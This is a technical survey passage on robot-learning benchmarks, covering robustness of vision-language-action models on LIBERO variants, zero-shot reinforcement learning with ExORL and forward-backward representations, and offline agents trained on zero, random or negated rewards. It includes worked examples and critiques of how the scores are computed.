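Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and wording. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with new starting poses, which the training data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera angles in training differed from those in the test by just 5 degrees, so the camera gain suggests that the model covers a wider range of views more than it suggests that the model can handle unfamiliar ones.

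Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 recordings with objects and fixtures in random places, then trained a policy called RageVLA that receives a list of the objects and their estimated positions. RageVLA averaged 72% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5. It scored about 59% on swapped positions and 52% on changed tasks.

Singh and Kanjilal checked that RageVLA was using the positions by giving each object in its list another object's position while leaving the camera images correct. A memorised motion would still have worked in the original layouts, but success there fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is much stronger evidence that the policy uses the positions than the score alone. But the policy recognises only LIBERO's kinds of object, and Singh and Kanjilal make no claim about its ability beyond the benchmark.

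### Results in 2026

Newer models score higher on altered images, even when trained only on the standard demonstrations. On LIBERO-Plus, where OpenVLA-OFT had scored 69.6%, *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points above π0.5. Changes in camera angle and starting pose remain difficult for some models. One tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80% overall, but 66% on camera angles and 61% on starting poses. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which changes only the robot's hardware set-up, found that the pooled success rate of eight models fell from at least 93% on the standard tasks to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest.

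Progress on new positions and tasks has been slower. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds in 98.4% of standard attempts but only 8.8% with changed positions and 5.0% with changed tasks. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports 18% and 21% for these changes, respectively.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They used reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations, to train Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in text before each movement. Its success on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, still well below π0.5's 96.9%, but it reached 57.5% with swapped positions and 57.4% on changed tasks. The paper compares the 57.4% with the leaderboard's 0.75% for π0.5. The rerun's 26% is probably a fairer comparison and leaves a lead of about 31 points.

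Reinforcement learning alone does not explain this robustness. RIPT-VLA, which added reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly less than OpenVLA-OFT without it. Tang and colleagues' model could already interpret text and images, and its performance depended heavily on reasoning. With reasoning effort set to low, it succeeded in only 21.9% of standard LIBERO attempts.

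The same paper reports that GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning, scores 80.6% at maximum effort. The small policy that cannot read averages 97.6% on the same four suites, so it ranks far above GPT-6 Astra on the standard score, even though GPT-6 Astra can take on tasks it was never shown. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), where agents also choose their own camera views, GPT-6 Astra had the best score of seven agents, 45 out of 100. It identified the target well but was less reliable at harder manipulation.

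The latest successors test more kinds of disturbance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that occur while the robot is working, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures the drop in each policy's score relative to its own score in the unaltered scene, which separates robustness from basic skill.

### Simulated scores and real robots

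The most direct check would be to rank many models on LIBERO and on real tasks, then compare the rankings. Jiang and colleagues consider this impractical because researchers have not agreed on a set of real tasks, and retraining every model on the same demonstrations would cost too much.

Some evidence comes from SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates two real robot set-ups. Ide and colleagues compared its scores with real-robot rankings using Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Their harder test, which measured success at moved positions, revealed weaknesses, but it had the same τ as the standard score, so it was no better at predicting how models would rank on a real robot.

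A policy can also score high on SimplerEnv because its training data closely resembles the test. X-VLA scored 95.8% on the benchmark's tasks for one of the robots. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate small policy for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in the simulator right beside the test positions. Together, these policies scored 94.8% without any real-robot data.

Tang and colleagues tested three versions of a Qwen model in 30 trials each on a real two-armed robot that was not part of the training. The original model succeeded in none. After training on LIBERO, it scored 74.4% on that benchmark but succeeded in only seven of the real trials. After further simulated training on the two kinds of task used in the trials, it succeeded in 18. Skills learned in simulation can therefore carry over to a real robot, but results from three versions of one model cannot show whether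 LIBERO ranks different models correctly.

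## ExORL: one agent, many reward functions

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience without rewards, whereas LIBERO's models learn from demonstrations of the tasks they will face. After training, the tester gives the agent a reward function, and the agent must perform well immediately. The reward can be any function of the state, such as a walking robot's speed. OGBench's goals are a special case in which the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

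Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that the problem is easy in principle, because one could list every reward function to some precision and train a policy for each. They ask for a more practical solution, a single compact model that can turn a reward into a policy using only elementary calculations, with no further training or planning.

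### Recordings made without a task

*URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), lets an agent explore for up to two million steps without a task reward, then fine-tunes it on each task for 100,000 steps. While exploring, the agent rewards itself, for example for reaching states that it predicts badly or has seldom seen. The benchmark has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm), each with four tasks. The walker has to stand, walk, run and flip. None of the eight exploration methods tested solved the benchmark.

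A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores from camera images. It also said that a main limitation of URLB is that the environment is almost identical during exploration and fine-tuning. URLB measures how quickly an agent adapts, because the agent gets new experience of each task during fine-tuning.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept the explorers' recordings and discarded the explorers. Their framework, ExORL (exploratory data for offline reinforcement learning), has three steps:

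1. Collect a dataset, usually a million steps, with one of URLB's eight methods or with random actions.
2. Relabel it by computing the reward of every recorded transition under a chosen reward function.
3. Learn a policy from the relabelled data with an offline method.

Plain TD3 has no safeguard against unseen actions, but it usually beat conservative Q-learning and two other offline methods on these data. A similar algorithm had failed on D4RL's hopper data. Yarats and colleagues suspect that exploration leaves fewer gaps in the data where value estimates can go wrong.

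They also compared exploration data with recordings of an agent learning to make the walker stand. Averaged over the walker's four tasks, training on the exploration data improved performance by 106%. One exploration dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, but performance on running was further from optimal. Because they trained a new policy for each reward, their results show that one dataset can be enough for several rewards, but not that one agent can be.

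### How a reward becomes a task vector

Zero-shot methods split the value of an action into two parts. For a given policy, let M(s,a,s′) be the discounted number of times the agent will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s. A visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit on the step after that counts as γ, and so on. Then

Q(s,a) = sum over states s′ of M(s,a,s′) × r(s′)

The states an agent visits depend on the environment and its policy but not on the reward, so it can learn to predict those visits from recordings that contain no rewards.

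Suppose there are three rooms in a row. The agent can move left, stay or move right, γ is 0.5, and each step earns the reward of the room where the agent ends up. The task vector z has one number per room. Before it knows the reward, the agent draws many such vectors, treats each as if it were the reward, and learns the best policy for it and the room visits that policy produces.

Later, a user labels a sample of recorded states with rewards of 2 in the left room, 0 in the middle and 3 on the right. The agent averages the labels for each room and gets z = (2, 0, 3). Another user wants the agent in the middle room and sets the reward to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so z = (0, 1, 0). In both cases the agent multiplies the visits it has already learned by z and takes the action with the highest total. The table shows the calculation for an agent in the middle room.

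| Task vector | First action | Visits to left, middle, right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 3) | left | 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| (2, 0, 3) | stay | 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| (2, 0, 3) | right | 0, 0, 2 | 6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | left | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | stay | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | right | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

Staying in a room forever counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits. The agent moves right under the first reward and stays under the second, with no learning in between. If it starts in the left room under the first reward, it stays there, because staying is worth 4 and moving right is worth 3. No single goal would produce both of these choices.

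The agent's behaviour also depends on which states are in the labelled sample. If the first user's sample had contained no states from the right room, the third number would have been 0, and the agent in the middle would have gone left.

A robot has far too many states for one number each. Successor features replace the rooms with a short list of features φ(s), perhaps 50 numbers, that describe a state. The agent learns ψ(s,a,z), the discounted sum of the features it will encounter. The full procedure is:

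1. Before the reward arrives, learn φ by some separate method. Then learn ψ and a policy for many random vectors z.
2. When the reward arrives, use linear regression on the labelled states to find the z for which φ(s)·z is closest to r(s).
3. In each state, take the action with the largest ψ(s,a,z)·z. If the actions are continuous, a policy network trained in the first step approximates this choice.

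Forward-backward representations do not need a separate method for the features. They approximate the visits with two vectors, which the agent learns together:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) × (share of s′ in the data)

The forward vector F describes where the policy for z leads. The backward vector B can be thought of as a summary of the possible routes to a state, in the words of *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Training uses a Bellman equation for visits, in which the visits expected from here equal one visit to the next state plus γ times the visits expected from there. The task vector is a plain average over the labelled states:

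z = average of r(s) × B(s)

The agent then takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z)·z. If each of the three rooms makes up a third of the data, B could be (3, 0, 0) for the left room, (0, 3, 0) for the middle and (0, 0, 3) for the right. The first reward then gives z = [2 × (3, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 3)] / 3 = (2, 0, 3), as before.

If the approximation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal. F(s,a,z)·z is then the true value of each action under the policy for z, and that policy takes the highest-valued action in every state, so its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation.

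### Scores against agents trained on each reward

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features that each learned φ differently. The 13 tasks were four each for the walker, the half-cheetah and the four-legged robot, plus one maze task that covered 20 goals. They trained most methods ten times on each of three ExORL datasets. The RND data came from an explorer that sought states it predicted badly, the Proto data from one that tried to cover as many states as possible, and the APS data from one that learned distinct skills. The agent received the goal directly in the maze and inferred each of the other tasks from 10,000 labelled states.

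Each score is the agent's return as a percentage of the return of TD3 trained offline on the same dataset with the task's own rewards. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% overall and 85% on the RND data. The best successor features, from a method that gives similar features to states that follow one another in the recordings, averaged 74%. One forward-backward agent per body, trained without any of the rewards, therefore averaged about four-fifths of the return of agents trained on each reward separately.

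The raw returns, which can reach 1,000, vary more than these averages suggest. The table gives the forward-backward results for some of the tasks.

| Task | RND data | APS data | Proto data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 890 | 822 | 902 |
| Walker, walk | 760 | 817 | 917 |
| Walker, flip | 578 | 413 | 507 |
| Walker, run | 388 | 346 | 336 |
| Half-cheetah, run | 247 | 267 | 210 |
| Four-legged robot, stand | 815 | 924 | 287 |
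| Maze | 710 | 410 | 326 |

With the Proto data, the four-legged robot failed at every task, even when TD3 trained it with the true rewards. The percentage scores do not show this failure because they are relative to TD3's results, and a poor policy can still match a poor reference. Touati and colleagues say the weak reference somewhat artificially raised the overall score of one of the successor-feature methods.

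The four-legged robot's tasks also seem to be a weak test of what the agent has learned about its world. With the RND data, successor features based on an untrained random network beat forward-backward representations on all four tasks, for example by 919 to 815 on standing. In the maze, the random features scored 9, while forward-backward representations scored 710.

Touati and colleagues tuned their settings by hand on the walker with the RND data, partly by watching its task scores. They reused those settings everywhere except in the maze, where some settings differed. The tuning may slightly inflate the walker's RND results, but they did not tune the settings on the half-cheetah or the four-legged robot.

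### When the recordings are poor

Like other offline methods, these agents cannot perform tasks that are too different from the recorded actions. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) write in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that forward-backward agents tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest when the data cover too little. A task vector then still produces a policy, but many different rewards produce nearly the same one.

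Wider exploration does not always help. In ExORL's tests on the robot arm, data from random actions gave better results than data from any of the exploration methods, because those methods mostly moved the arm outside its useful workspace.

A large and varied dataset may not be enough to train an agent with a complicated body either. Tirinzoni and colleagues recorded all 30 million steps that one of their humanoid agents took while learning by practice. They then trained a forward-backward agent offline on these recordings, with a safeguard against overestimated values, and it performed substantially worse than the agent that had practised. ExORL's walker and half-cheetah are much easier to control, so success on them is little evidence that a method would work on a humanoid.

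### Meta Motivo and its human raters

Meta Motivo is the humanoid agent that learned by practice. Its body has 23 powered parts, and each action is 69 numbers, compared with six for the walker. It practised in the simulator and also learned from about 29 hours of human motion capture. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the agent received a higher reward for movements that looked human. Meta Motivo received no task rewards, so it tests zero-shot behaviour, but it doesn't test offline learning because it practised in the simulator.

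Tirinzoni and colleagues tested it on 45 reward functions, for tasks such as moving at a set speed, raising the arms, jumping and crawling. On average it scored 61% as high as TD3 agents trained by practice on each reward, and a larger version reached 72%. Results varied widely by task. The smaller version slightly outscored TD3 at standing with both arms low, but earned only 3% and 1% of TD3's return on two tasks that rewarded spinning about one axis of the body. A plain forward-backward agent without the motion capture scored 10% overall and could barely stand up.

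They then showed videos of both agents to 50 human raters. Each task had one video of Meta Motivo and one video of the best of three TD3 agents, in random order and without labels. For the reward tasks, the raters read a description such as "standing with left hand low (at hip height) and right hand high (above head)". The raters judged whether each agent had done the task and which one looked more human.

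The raters found the two agents about equally successful on the reward tasks, although TD3 had earned much more reward. They thought Meta Motivo looked more human in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On 50 separate pose-reaching tasks, they preferred Meta Motivo in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%.

The comparison shows that return was a poor guide to how natural the movement looked to the raters. The reward functions left a lot unspecified, and TD3 found high-scoring behaviour that no person would choose. For example, one reward function gives a high score for moving fast, in any direction and any style. Both agents satisfy it, but Meta Motivo runs forwards, probably because most people in the motion-capture recordings it learned from did, while TD3 moves in a completely unnatural way. The comparison does not show that zero-shot agents move more naturally than task-trained ones, because only Meta Motivo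 had learned from human movement. A TD3 agent with the same motion capture might have looked just as natural.

### What a finite task vector leaves out

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward function, while successor features depend on the features chosen beforehand. The difference is smaller in practice, because with a vector of d numbers, both methods guarantee the best policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of d features. For any other reward, the agent acts as if it had received the closest weighted sum. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) calls this projecting the reward onto the features.

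Suppose the only feature in the three-room example is position, with −1 for the left room, 0 for the middle and 1 for the right. Regression turns the rewards (2, 0, 3) into z = 0.5, so the agent acts as if the rewards were (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and always goes right. From the left room this earns 3, when staying would have earned 4. Regression turns the reward for being in the middle, (0, 1, 0), into z = 0. Every action then has a value of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing one that leads to the middle room.

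In Touati and colleagues' maze, several methods learned features that amounted to the agent's two coordinates. These describe the agent's position perfectly, but a weighted sum of coordinates always increases in one direction, so it cannot represent a reward for reaching a point in the middle of a room. These methods scored 15 or less on the RND and APS data.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that if rewards can depend on both state and action, an exact forward-backward representation needs a vector with at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. That is nine for three rooms with three actions, and infinitely many for a robot with continuous joint angles. With fewer numbers, some rewards make the error in the estimated values arbitrarily large. In the example with one feature, multiplying the reward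 for the middle room by 1,000 raises the true value of staying there to 2,000, while the estimate remains 0.

Short vectors can still work well if the features suit the tasks. On a ring with any number of positions, the agent needs only two features, the sine and cosine of its angle, to reach every position by the shortest route. Meta Motivo's results improved as the vector grew to between 128 and 256 numbers. It never learned cartwheels, backflips or the hardest yoga poses with 32 or 64, and it got worse with 512 because the rest of the network and the training settings had not been scaled up to match. Meta Motivo's B also depends only on the state, so it doesn't account for the penalty for forceful actions that many of the 45 rewards include.

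Zheng and colleagues also found that F and the policies keep changing each other's training targets, because the policies depend on F and F has to predict where they lead. Their one-step version learns only where the fixed behaviour policy leads, then picks the best first action for the new reward. This makes training more stable but loses the guarantee of an optimal policy. They report a 24% average improvement in zero-shot performance across ten sets of tasks.

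Some objectives, such as making the agent's behavior as varied as possible, are not reward functions of this kind. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the method to these objectives and tests it on ExORL data.

### How different the test rewards are

The usual ExORL rewards are too few and too closely related for a high average score to show that an agent's limited vector can express most useful rewards. In the half-cheetah's walking task, the reward rises with forward speed up to 2 metres per second, and in the running task up to 10. An agent that runs at full speed earns the maximum on both. The other two tasks reward the same movements backwards. Two fixed behaviours could therefore solve all four tasks, and the agent would only have to infer from the reward which way to run. The walker's rewards for standing,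 walking and running also overlap, since all of them favour an upright body.

The test had changed little by late 2026. *ABI* (2026) uses 20 rewards, 12 for the walker, the half-cheetah and the four-legged robot. The other eight are for moving a point, and a few, such as tracing a loop or a square, are less like the rest. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) also uses 20 tasks in four domains from the same suite and adds OGBench tasks.

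These tests also don't always use separate reward functions for tuning and scoring. *ABI* chooses its settings on ten practice episodes per task and reports scores from 20 others, which have new starting positions but the same reward functions. A tester could instead choose the settings on some reward functions and report results only on others. The tester could also report how one fixed policy, such as running forwards, scores on every reward function. If the fixed policy did nearly as well as the zero-shot agent, the agent's score would be poor evidence that it had used the reward.

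Comparisons between papers also need care. *SUAF* (2026) infers each task from 100,000 labelled transitions, ten times as many as Touati and colleagues used. It also reports that the one-step method's released code has a deeper and narrower backward network than its published settings specify.

Even a much wider set of rewards would test only one kind of generalisation, because each ExORL agent is trained and tested in the same body, under the same physics. If the walker's legs were made longer, the agent's learned predictions of which states it will visit would be wrong for every reward.

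## Training on false rewards: does the score depend on the reward?

ExORL's zero-shot agents receive a reward function only after training, whereas in ordinary offline learning the rewards are in the dataset from the start. To test whether an agent's score depends on those rewards, researchers can replace them with zeros, a constant, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They then train on the altered data and score the resulting policy on the true reward. On many D4RL datasets the score hardly changes, and sometimes it goes up.

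### Zero and constant rewards on D4RL

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) needed datasets for testing methods that learn a reward function from people's judgements. A dataset can't test these methods if the agent does equally well without any reward. They therefore trained four offline algorithms on 17 D4RL datasets with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average.

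The table shows some of the returns for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to high returns. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Dataset | True rewards | Constant | Zeros | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Flow, merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
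| Half-cheetah, random data | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Half-cheetah, medium data | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The last column measures how much AWR loses without the true rewards:

degradation = 100 × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W)

The degradation is (T − B) / (T − W), where T is the return with the true rewards, and B and W are the best and worst of the other three returns in the row. For the maze, this gives (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 86.3%. Only the reward identifies which of the many recorded destinations is the goal. For the half-cheetah's medium data, it gives (4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8) = 2.5%. On the hopper's medium data, training with the constant reward produced a higher return than training with the true one, so the degradation is counted as 0.

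When the random policy scores very poorly, the percentage shrinks because its denominator grows. On the half-cheetah's random data, AWR scored 11.0 with the true rewards and at best −48.3 without them. This drop counts as only 20.0% because random actions earn −285.8. If random actions had earned the same as the constant-reward agent, it would have counted as 98%.

That dataset is right at the 20% threshold that Shin and colleagues used to select datasets where the reward matters. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), used a 25% threshold and selected the same five datasets.

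The kitchen figures are unreliable. Shin and colleagues list a degradation of 25.0% for the "complete" data, where the returns, rounded to one decimal, are 0.3 with true rewards and 0.3 with zero rewards. Rounding could explain that figure, but not the 16.7% listed for the "mixed" data, where the return was 0.5 with the constant reward and 0.3 with the true reward, so the formula gives a degradation of 0.

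Low degradation can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true rewards. On the hopper's expert data, AWR earned only 571.7 with true rewards, while D4RL's reference expert earns 3,234.3. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal here. On the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, AWR's degradation is 4.6%. Conservative Q-learning earned 5,602.9 on the same data with true rewards and at most 1,145.4 with false ones, a degradation of 73% by the same formula. (The paper's appendix gives 79.6%, because it divides by the true-reward return alone.)

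### How early endings reveal the task

AWR weights each recorded action by

weight = exp((R − V) / β)

R is the return that followed the action, V is the average return from that state, and β sets how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero, so every weight is 1. AWR is then identical to behavioural cloning, as Shin and colleagues point out.

A constant reward gives the same result only if all episodes last equally long. Suppose the constant is 1, and two recorded hoppers pass through the same state. The first falls 20 steps later and the second 100 steps later. Ignoring discounting, R is 20 for the first and 100 for the second, and V is 60. With β = 40, the weights are 0.37 and 2.7, so the agent copies the second hopper about seven times as strongly as the first, and the constant reward in effect rewards not falling.

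The hopper results fit this explanation. Agents trained on the constant reward earned more than agents trained on zeros on all five hopper datasets, and on the random data they earned 129.8 against 29.1. Half-cheetah episodes never end early, and agents trained on the constant reward earned more on only three of the five half-cheetah datasets, by small margins.

### Negated rewards

Ending episodes early helps an agent trained on a constant positive reward, but it should mislead agents trained on reversed rewards, because surviving longer then brings a larger penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these agents still did well.

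The study covered about 16,000 trained agents, most of them trained on 15 D4RL running datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. The false rewards were zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negatives of the true rewards. The five algorithms were conservative Q-learning, IQL, the Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. The last two are provably pessimistic, meaning that they evaluate a policy by an unfavourable estimate of its value that still fits the data.

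The table gives normalised scores for ATAC, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random numbers | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
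| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The hopper's true reward is 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated version punishes it for surviving and for moving forwards. Yet ATAC, trained on the medium data with negated rewards, hopped forwards for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000. The policy that collected the data averaged 457 steps.

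Even a method that beats behavior cloning may not have learned from the rewards. ATAC beat cloning by 41 points on the hopper's medium data when trained with every reward set to zero.

### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world that contains a key (reward 1) and lava (reward −1). Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava and otherwise ran to the end of the episode. An agent that reached the key could stay on it indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm learned to reach the key from all three kinds of false reward, but behavior cloning on the same data failed.

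In a simplified version with one decision, the agent stands between the lava on its left and the key on its right. The true reward is −1 for entering the lava and 1 for each step on the key, with γ = 0.9. The recorded data don't include what happens after the agent enters the lava, so a pessimistic learner gives that future a value of −100.

| Rewards in the data | Value of going left | Value of going right |
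|---|---|---|
| true | −1 − 90 = −91 | 10 |
| zeros | 0 − 90 = −90 | 0 |
| negatives | 1 − 90 = −89 | −10 |

The agent goes right in every row. With the negated rewards, it predicts negative rewards on the key forever, but it assigns a lower value to leaving the data. With milder pessimism, such as a value of −5 for the unknown future, the last row would be −3.5 for the lava and −10 for the key, and the agent would walk into the lava.

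Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long term a survival instinct. Cloning lacks it because a clone copies recorded actions one at a time, including steps into the lava.

The survival instinct produces good behaviour only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that every policy that stays within the data does well on the true task. One source is length bias, where longer recorded episodes are also better ones. It arises naturally when a recording ends because a robot falls or a human supervisor steps in to prevent an accident. Data from a perfect expert also have a positive bias, because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert.

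Their main theorem assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, that the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and that the data have a positive bias for some set of reward functions. Under these assumptions, training on any reward in that set gives a policy that rarely leaves the data and whose true return is close to the best possible. The set does not have to include the true reward.

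The proof treats the pessimistic learner as solving a constrained problem:

maximise the return under the recorded rewards, without ever leaving the data

If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the reward that the learner maximises hardly matters. Offline learning can therefore succeed with either correct rewards or positively biased data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for the practical difficulty of finding such a policy with a neural network.

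### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose to estimate a dataset's positive bias from the worst of the three false-reward results:

bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negative), 0)

Each J is a return under the true reward, and J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is a normalised score of 100, ATAC's results give a bias of 100 / (100 − 91.5) = 11.8 for the hopper's medium data and 100 / (100 − 41.0) = 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert data. On the hopper's expert data, ATAC's worst false-reward score is 110.7, so the denominator is 0 and the bias is infinite.

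The estimate is supposed to describe the data, but it also depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning's worst false-reward score on the same expert data is 0.7, which gives a bias of 1.0, the lowest possible value for a score of 0 or more. A low estimate can mean either that the data have little bias or that the algorithm failed to exploit it.

### Where the reward matters

Half-cheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so all the recordings last 1,000 steps and have no length bias. On the medium data, training on false rewards only matched the score of cloning, but about 43 of ATAC's 51 points could still be reached without the true rewards. This agrees with the low degradation that Shin and colleagues measured.

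The reward has a much clearer effect on the medium-expert data. The half-cheetah can stay within the data for the full episode by following either the medium or the expert behaviour, so the algorithm needs the true rewards to tell the two apart. ATAC scored 91.5 with true rewards and between 41 and 46 with false ones, about the level of the weaker behaviour.

The medium-replay data for the hopper and the walker also contain several ways to survive. Agents trained on false rewards scored lower there than agents trained on true ones. But ATAC trained on false rewards still scored well above behavior cloning on both datasets, so the effect had not disappeared.

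The reward can add little when the data come from an expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) that when the expert is perfect and the environment has no special structure, no offline method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee than cloning. They expect offline reinforcement learning to do better than cloning with noisy data and long tasks, or when only a few states require exactly the right action. Those settings are better for testing whether the reward has an effect.

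Li and colleagues conclude that the wider coverage of exploration data like ExORL's improves the best policy an agent can learn from correct rewards, but also makes the agent more sensitive to incorrect ones. They present this sensitivity as a reason not to collect varied data by default. For a benchmark, it is an advantage because the score then depends on the reward.

### Problems with the comparison

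Besides changing the rewards in the hopper and walker data, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls. If the data include falls as ordinary endings, an agent can fall and still stay within the data, so the survival instinct no longer protects it from falling.

To isolate the effect of this change, they removed the falls but kept the true rewards. ATAC and PSPI scored about the same as before in most cases, while IQL and conservative Q-learning did much worse. On the walker's medium data, conservative Q-learning dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 with the true rewards. It scored 2.0 with zero rewards, so its failure under false rewards there is almost no evidence about the effect of the rewards.

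Removing the falls also explains some of the cases where false rewards seemed better than true ones. On the hopper's random data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the original data and 22.6 with zero rewards. It scored 18.8 with true rewards and the falls removed, so most of the apparent gain came from removing the falls.

The true reward also influenced the results through tuning. For each dataset and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues ran the policies, measured their true returns, and used those returns to choose one or two settings that control pessimism. They had at most four combinations to choose from, and the reported scores come from new training runs, so the tuning is unlikely to explain a 40-point lead over cloning. But someone who had no reward function could not choose the settings this way.

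The Meta-World results depend even more on the set-up. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts per task, ten from a script that solves the task and 100 from the same script with noise added. They tested the trained policies on 50 new goal positions. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts when trained on true rewards, 88% when trained on zeros and 92% when trained on negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning.

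Li and colleagues had changed Meta-World so that success ended the episode, which the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever. Failed attempts ran until the 500-step limit. In the original Meta-World, successful and failed attempts last equally long, and Li and colleagues say that such data would not generally have a positive bias. Their result is therefore evidence about goal-reaching data in which success ends the episode, not about Meta-World scores in general.

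### A hidden advantage or a useful property

The survival instinct confounds comparisons between algorithms. The next table adds up the normalised scores that Li and colleagues report on the nine datasets that papers use most often. These are the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for all three runners. Cloning's total is 470.0.

| Algorithm | True rewards | Zeros | Random numbers | Negatives |
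|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPI | 772.0 | 567.0 | 576.7 | 545.4 |
| ATAC | 759.0 | 629.9 | 617.6 | 540.4 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 698.9 | 268.5 | 252.5 | 343.6 |
| IQL | 663.2 | 438.8 | 416.1 | 375.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 638.1 | 613.3 | 626.8 | 620.9 |

ATAC trained with zero rewards gets 83% of its true-reward total and comes within 34 points of IQL trained on the true rewards. Some or all of ATAC's lead over IQL on true rewards could therefore come from stronger pessimism on data where survival is enough to score well, though a reader who saw only the true-reward results would probably credit it to better use of the rewards. The Decision Transformer's total barely depends on the rewards, perhaps because it imitates recorded behaviour and never explicitly maximises a return. The false-reward totals for IQL and conservative Q-learning are hard to interpret because falls were removed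 from the hopper and walker data.

The same property could be useful outside benchmarks. Writing a good reward function is difficult, and an agent that behaves well despite a faulty one is safer to train. Li and colleagues argue that this property also removes the need to record dangerous behaviour, so a hospital, for example, would not have to harm patients to teach a policy what to avoid.

They tested the safety claim on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task did so on seven, though it often earned more reward. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Removing unsafe transitions is therefore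 a strong baseline but does not guarantee safety. In theory, the method is safe only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data, and the circle tasks may not meet that condition.

Robustness to a wrong reward also makes an agent harder to correct. Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards may not remove a social bias in the recordings. In their experiments with negated rewards, the hopper kept doing what the new rewards penalized. This robustness is useful only if the data is closer than the reward to what people want.

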